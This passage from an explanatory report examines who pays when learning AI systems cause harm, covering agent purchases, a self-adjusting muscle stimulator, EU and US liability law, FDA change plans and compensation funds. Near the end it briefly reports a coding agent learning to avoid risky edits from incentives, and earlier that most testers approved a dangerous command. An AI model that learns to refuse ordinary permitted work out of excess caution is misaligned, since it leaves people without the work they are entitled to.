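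Such terms apply only as far as the law allows. In PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expect courts to scrutinise disclaimers by companies that designed or controlled the agent. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm on its own. But the user would still need a legal claim, and American courts seldom award damages for negligence when the only loss is financial.

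OpenAI's agents gained the ability to pay in November 2026, through a service called ChatGPT Wallet. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) explains that for every purchase, the user must review the items and the total, then approve them with a fingerprint or face scan, which creates a record of what they authorised. This gives the user a chance to notice the hard chair, but it also gives everyone else evidence that the user agreed to buy it. Approval is weak evidence that someone checked, as Anthropic found when most of its paid testers let a dangerous command through. The approval step may not last, because OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, as Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*.

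The seller's returns policy matters more than any of these rules. American federal law gives online shoppers no general right to return something just because they don't like it. In the EU, a consumer can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, and normally loses only the return postage. There are exceptions, such as custom-made goods and hotel bookings for fixed dates. This right protects buyers unusually well when an agent misreads their preferences, because they don't have to prove that it did.

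American Express announced protection against AI agents' mistakes in April 2026. Under the terms in *The next generation of commerce*, the company would refund purchases that differ from what the cardholder had confirmed they wanted. The agent must be registered and must have sent American Express the confirmed request, and the cardholder must first try to return the item. In November, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* described the protection as already available, though American Express's terms presented it as a future service.

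The company may reject claims when the request was subjective, such as a request for the "best" item. A request for a "comfortable" chair would probably fall under this exclusion, while a request for one "with adjustable arms" would not. The protection therefore covers an agent that ignores a clear instruction, but not one that misjudges the user's taste. The exclusion is understandable, since anyone could claim afterwards that a chair wasn't comfortable enough.

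Sellers do have to answer for their own software. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, recalls that Air Canada had to honour a discount its chatbot had promised, after arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The outcome for the chair therefore depends on who made the mistake and where:

| What happened | Who probably pays |
|---|---|
| The agent misjudged what "comfortable" meant | User |
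| The agent ignored an instruction to buy only a chair with adjustable arms | User, unless a scheme like American Express's applies |
| The seller sent a different chair | Seller, after a card dispute |
| The seller's chatbot wrongly told the agent that the user could return the chair | Seller |
| The agent misjudged the user's taste on an ordinary online purchase in the EU | User pays the return postage |

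### A stimulator burns its user

Suppose a company starts selling a muscle stimulator in the EU in 2027. The device adjusts its current according to the user's comfort ratings. One user has little feeling in their leg, so they keep rating stronger currents as comfortable, and after three weeks they have burns under an electrode.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under a directive from 1985. Both make a manufacturer pay for the harm a defective product does even if the manufacturer was careful. The new directive explicitly counts software as a product.

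A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the effect of the product's ability to keep learning and the particular needs of its intended users. Many people who need a muscle stimulator have reduced sensation, so a design that relies only on comfort ratings would be hard to defend. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

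Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. That defence would help the maker of a learning device, because the stimulator was harmless when it left the factory. The new directive removes this defence for defects due to software within the manufacturer's control, which includes machine-learning algorithms, according to the preamble. A manufacturer generally keeps control for as long as it can send the device updates.

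The manufacturer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would probably fail for burns on numb skin, a familiar danger, but it might succeed if a learned combination of settings did harm in a way that no researcher had foreseen. Countries may exclude the defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive.

The user has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. Learning makes this harder because the stimulator may have changed its settings again by the time an expert examines it. A court can order the manufacturer to hand over evidence, such as the device's logs, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the user shows that the defect or link is likely.

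A 2015 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice may also help users. The court held that if a group of pacemakers has an abnormally high risk of failure, each one can count as defective without proof that it has failed. Users whose devices run the same dangerous learning algorithm could make the same argument. The manufacturer would reply that each device has learned something different, so a fault in one proves little about the others.

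### When the result is merely unwanted

The directive deals with safety, so a stimulator isn't defective just because its owner dislikes the setting it chose. It also covers only certain kinds of damage:

| Result of the device's learning | Can the user claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Burns, or a fall that breaks a bone | Yes, if a defect caused them |
| A psychological injury that medicine recognises | Yes, if a defect caused it |
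| Loss of personal files | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| A month of settings the user dislikes | No |
| Money wasted on the wrong chair | No |

Most of the losses in the exoskeleton and hearing-aid trials would fall outside the directive. EU contract law covers a few of them. If the seller advertised that the stimulator would learn the owner's preferences within a month and it didn't, the owner could demand a repair and, if that failed, a lower price or a refund. The owner would be compensated for the discomfort only if national law provided for it. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

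Member states have to turn the Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025 that would replace its existing Product Liability Act and drop the €85 million cap on what a manufacturer owes for injuries from one defect. Users can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so if a country missed the deadline, its courts would have to apply the old law until the new one passed, interpreting it as far as possible in line with the directive.

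### The same burn in the United States

In the United States, the user would sue under state law, usually by arguing that the stimulator had a defective design or inadequate warnings. For a design claim, many states require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. The user could propose a sensor that cuts the current when the skin gets too hot. The user generally couldn't win just by showing that the device learned the wrong preference.

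Federal law stops some patients from getting this far. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval blocks most state-law safety claims about devices that have passed the strictest review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The main exception is a claim that the manufacturer broke FDA requirements. Deep brain stimulators go through the strictest review, while muscle stimulators and exoskeletons usually go through a lighter one that leaves most claims open. A brain-stimulation patient injured by a bad learned setting could therefore have a weaker claim than someone with a burned leg.

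### When the clinician is to blame

A clinician is usually liable only for failing to take reasonable care. If the manufacturer warned against using the stimulator on numb skin and the clinician didn't check, the patient would have a good claim against the clinician. In the United States, the warning could also defeat a failure-to-warn claim against the manufacturer, because manufacturers of prescription devices generally have to warn the doctor, not the patient.

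The clinician's position is harder when software picks the settings. In the deep brain stimulation trial by Louie and colleagues, the supervising specialist could have prevented many injuries, but a clinician who sees the patient once a month can't supervise what a device tries at home every day. Makers may still try to leave responsibility with clinicians. OpenAI, for example, requires users of its health-care product to verify the information and exercise independent professional judgement.

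Some countries do not require patients to prove who was careless. In one French case, a heated mattress with a faulty temperature control burned a 13-year-old during surgery. French law makes public hospitals pay for injuries from defective equipment even if the staff did nothing wrong, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that the old directive allowed this. The hospital can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, and it is much better placed to do so than a patient.

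### Limits on what a device may learn after release

Liability provides compensation after an injury, but regulators also try to prevent injuries by limiting how a medical device may change once it is on sale. In the United States, a significant change normally needs a new FDA review, which would be unworkable for software that changes every month. In 2022, Congress therefore gave the FDA the power to approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

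FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that the plan contain three parts:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, including what results would count as a pass
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The stimulator's maker could get approval to retrain its software every month, as long as the current stays between 1 and 4 milliamperes and each new version passes set tests. It would need a new review to allow 5 milliamperes or to sell the device for a different condition. The guidance covers changes that differ between clinics or patients as well as changes that are the same for every device, so a plan can include learning from one person. But if the approved software only picks a current within the approved range, this may count as normal operation and not need a plan.

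A change can pass the tests and still not suit everyone. If a new version makes one patient in 1,000 worse, a test on 200 patients has an 82 percent chance of including no such patient (0.999^200 = 0.82). So the manufacturer needs to monitor users after release and be able to restore the previous version.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices with AI. A system that changes substantially after release needs a new assessment, but changes that the provider specified and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. Providers must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased output distorts the data it later learns from. A stimulator would have this problem if it offered only strong currents and then learned only from ratings of those.

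The Act as adopted in 2024 was to apply from August 2026 to most high-risk uses and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the duties for medical devices don't yet apply in December 2026. Once they do, a violation could also help an injured user in court, because the Product Liability Directive presumes that a product is defective if it violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the user suffered.

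None of this limits a shopping agent or a thermostat in the same way. Their makers can usually change how these products learn without asking a regulator.

### Should operators pay?

The case for making operators pay is that they decide how much their systems explore, and they keep the data. A user can't set the exploration coefficient or see that a thousand other people have complained about the same setting. An operator who bears none of the loss also has too little reason to prevent it. Schneier argues that companies should be liable for AI agents as they are for human agents, since otherwise they could escape responsibility by replacing staff with software.

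In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) suggests deciding in advance who bears the loss, for example by assigning it to whoever can prevent it most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it made businesses without chip technology pay for certain counterfeit-card losses, which gave them a strong incentive to upgrade.

The cheapest way to prevent the burn is for the manufacturer to build in a limit. The chair case is less clear. The user could have asked for a soft seat, but the provider could also have had the agent buy only returnable goods when it was unsure of someone's taste. That change would protect every user, including those who don't know which details to mention.

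The main economic objection is that liability could stop useful learning. Suppose a trial costs the current user 5, gives the operator data worth 3 and benefits future users by 4. The trial is worth running because its total benefit of 7 exceeds its cost of 5. If the operator has to pay the user 5 and can't charge future users for their benefit, it loses 2 and won't run the trial. Without liability it would run this trial, but it would also run one that cost the user 5, gave the operator 3 and benefited nobody else.

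Full liability therefore works best if the operator can recover enough of the later benefit through its prices, which it can't do if competitors can copy what it learned. In that case, those who benefit could help pay for the trials, as in the schemes that pay users to explore.

Operators would also pass the cost of compensation on to users. If one order in 50 went wrong and each mistake cost $200 to fix, full compensation would add an average of $4 to the price of an order. People who give clear instructions would then subsidise those who don't, unless users bore part of their own losses. But a $4 charge on every order is easier to bear than an occasional $200 loss, especially for poor users.

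Excess caution is the more serious worry. A court can make an operator pay when the system tries a bad setting, but nobody sues because it never tried a good one. Cursor's coding agent learned to avoid risky edits because of a similar incentive. A liable manufacturer could likewise keep every current too low to help. It could also refuse to sell to people who are frail or have little physical sensation, who are more likely to get hurt and may most need a device that adapts.

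These objections are weakest for physical injury. Manufacturers already face strict liability for it in Europe, and a safety limit often costs little compared with a burn. The objections are much stronger when a system misjudges a user's taste, because nobody can verify the loss and letting the user return a purchase without giving a reason is cheaper than a legal dispute. A reasonable division would have operators pay for injuries and for ignoring clear instructions, and give users an easy way to reverse other mistakes.

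### Insurance and compensation without fault

Wagman points out that clear rules on who pays also make insurance easier, because insurers can price a risk once they know who bears it. In the EU, makers of medical devices must already have enough financial cover for their potential product liability.

Learning systems are hard to insure. Insurers estimate next year's claims from past ones, but a system that is still learning may behave differently next year. Insurers also prefer losses that occur independently, and one faulty update can harm thousands of users on the same day. In January 2026, the American insurance-data company Verisk introduced standard wording that lets insurers exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. A small operator could therefore be liable for damages it cannot pay.

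People in medical research often have better protection than customers. EU law requires countries to have a system for compensating people injured in clinical studies of medical devices. In Germany, the sponsor of such a study must hold insurance that pays even if nobody is legally liable, with at least €500,000 available for a death or permanent disability. In the United States, federal rules don't generally require researchers to offer compensation, but researchers must tell participants in riskier studies whether any is available.

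Someone who buys the stimulator once it is on sale may go through much the same trials as a research participant, without this insurance. A fund paid for by a levy on each device could cover these buyers. The United States has compensated people for certain vaccine injuries this way since 1988, using a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Claimants don't have to prove that the manufacturer did anything wrong.

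Suppose that 100,000 people buy the stimulator, one in 2,000 suffers a burn while it is learning, and the average payment is €20,000. The fund would need

100,000 × 1/2,000 × €20,000 = €1,000,000,

or €10 per device, plus running costs. Later buyers, who benefit from what the maker learned on earlier ones, would then share the cost of the early injuries. But a flat levy gives a careless manufacturer no reason to improve, so the levy should rise with the number of injuries its devices cause.

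A fund also needs a way to check claims. A doctor can confirm a burn, but can't confirm that someone spent a month with a stronger current than they would have liked.
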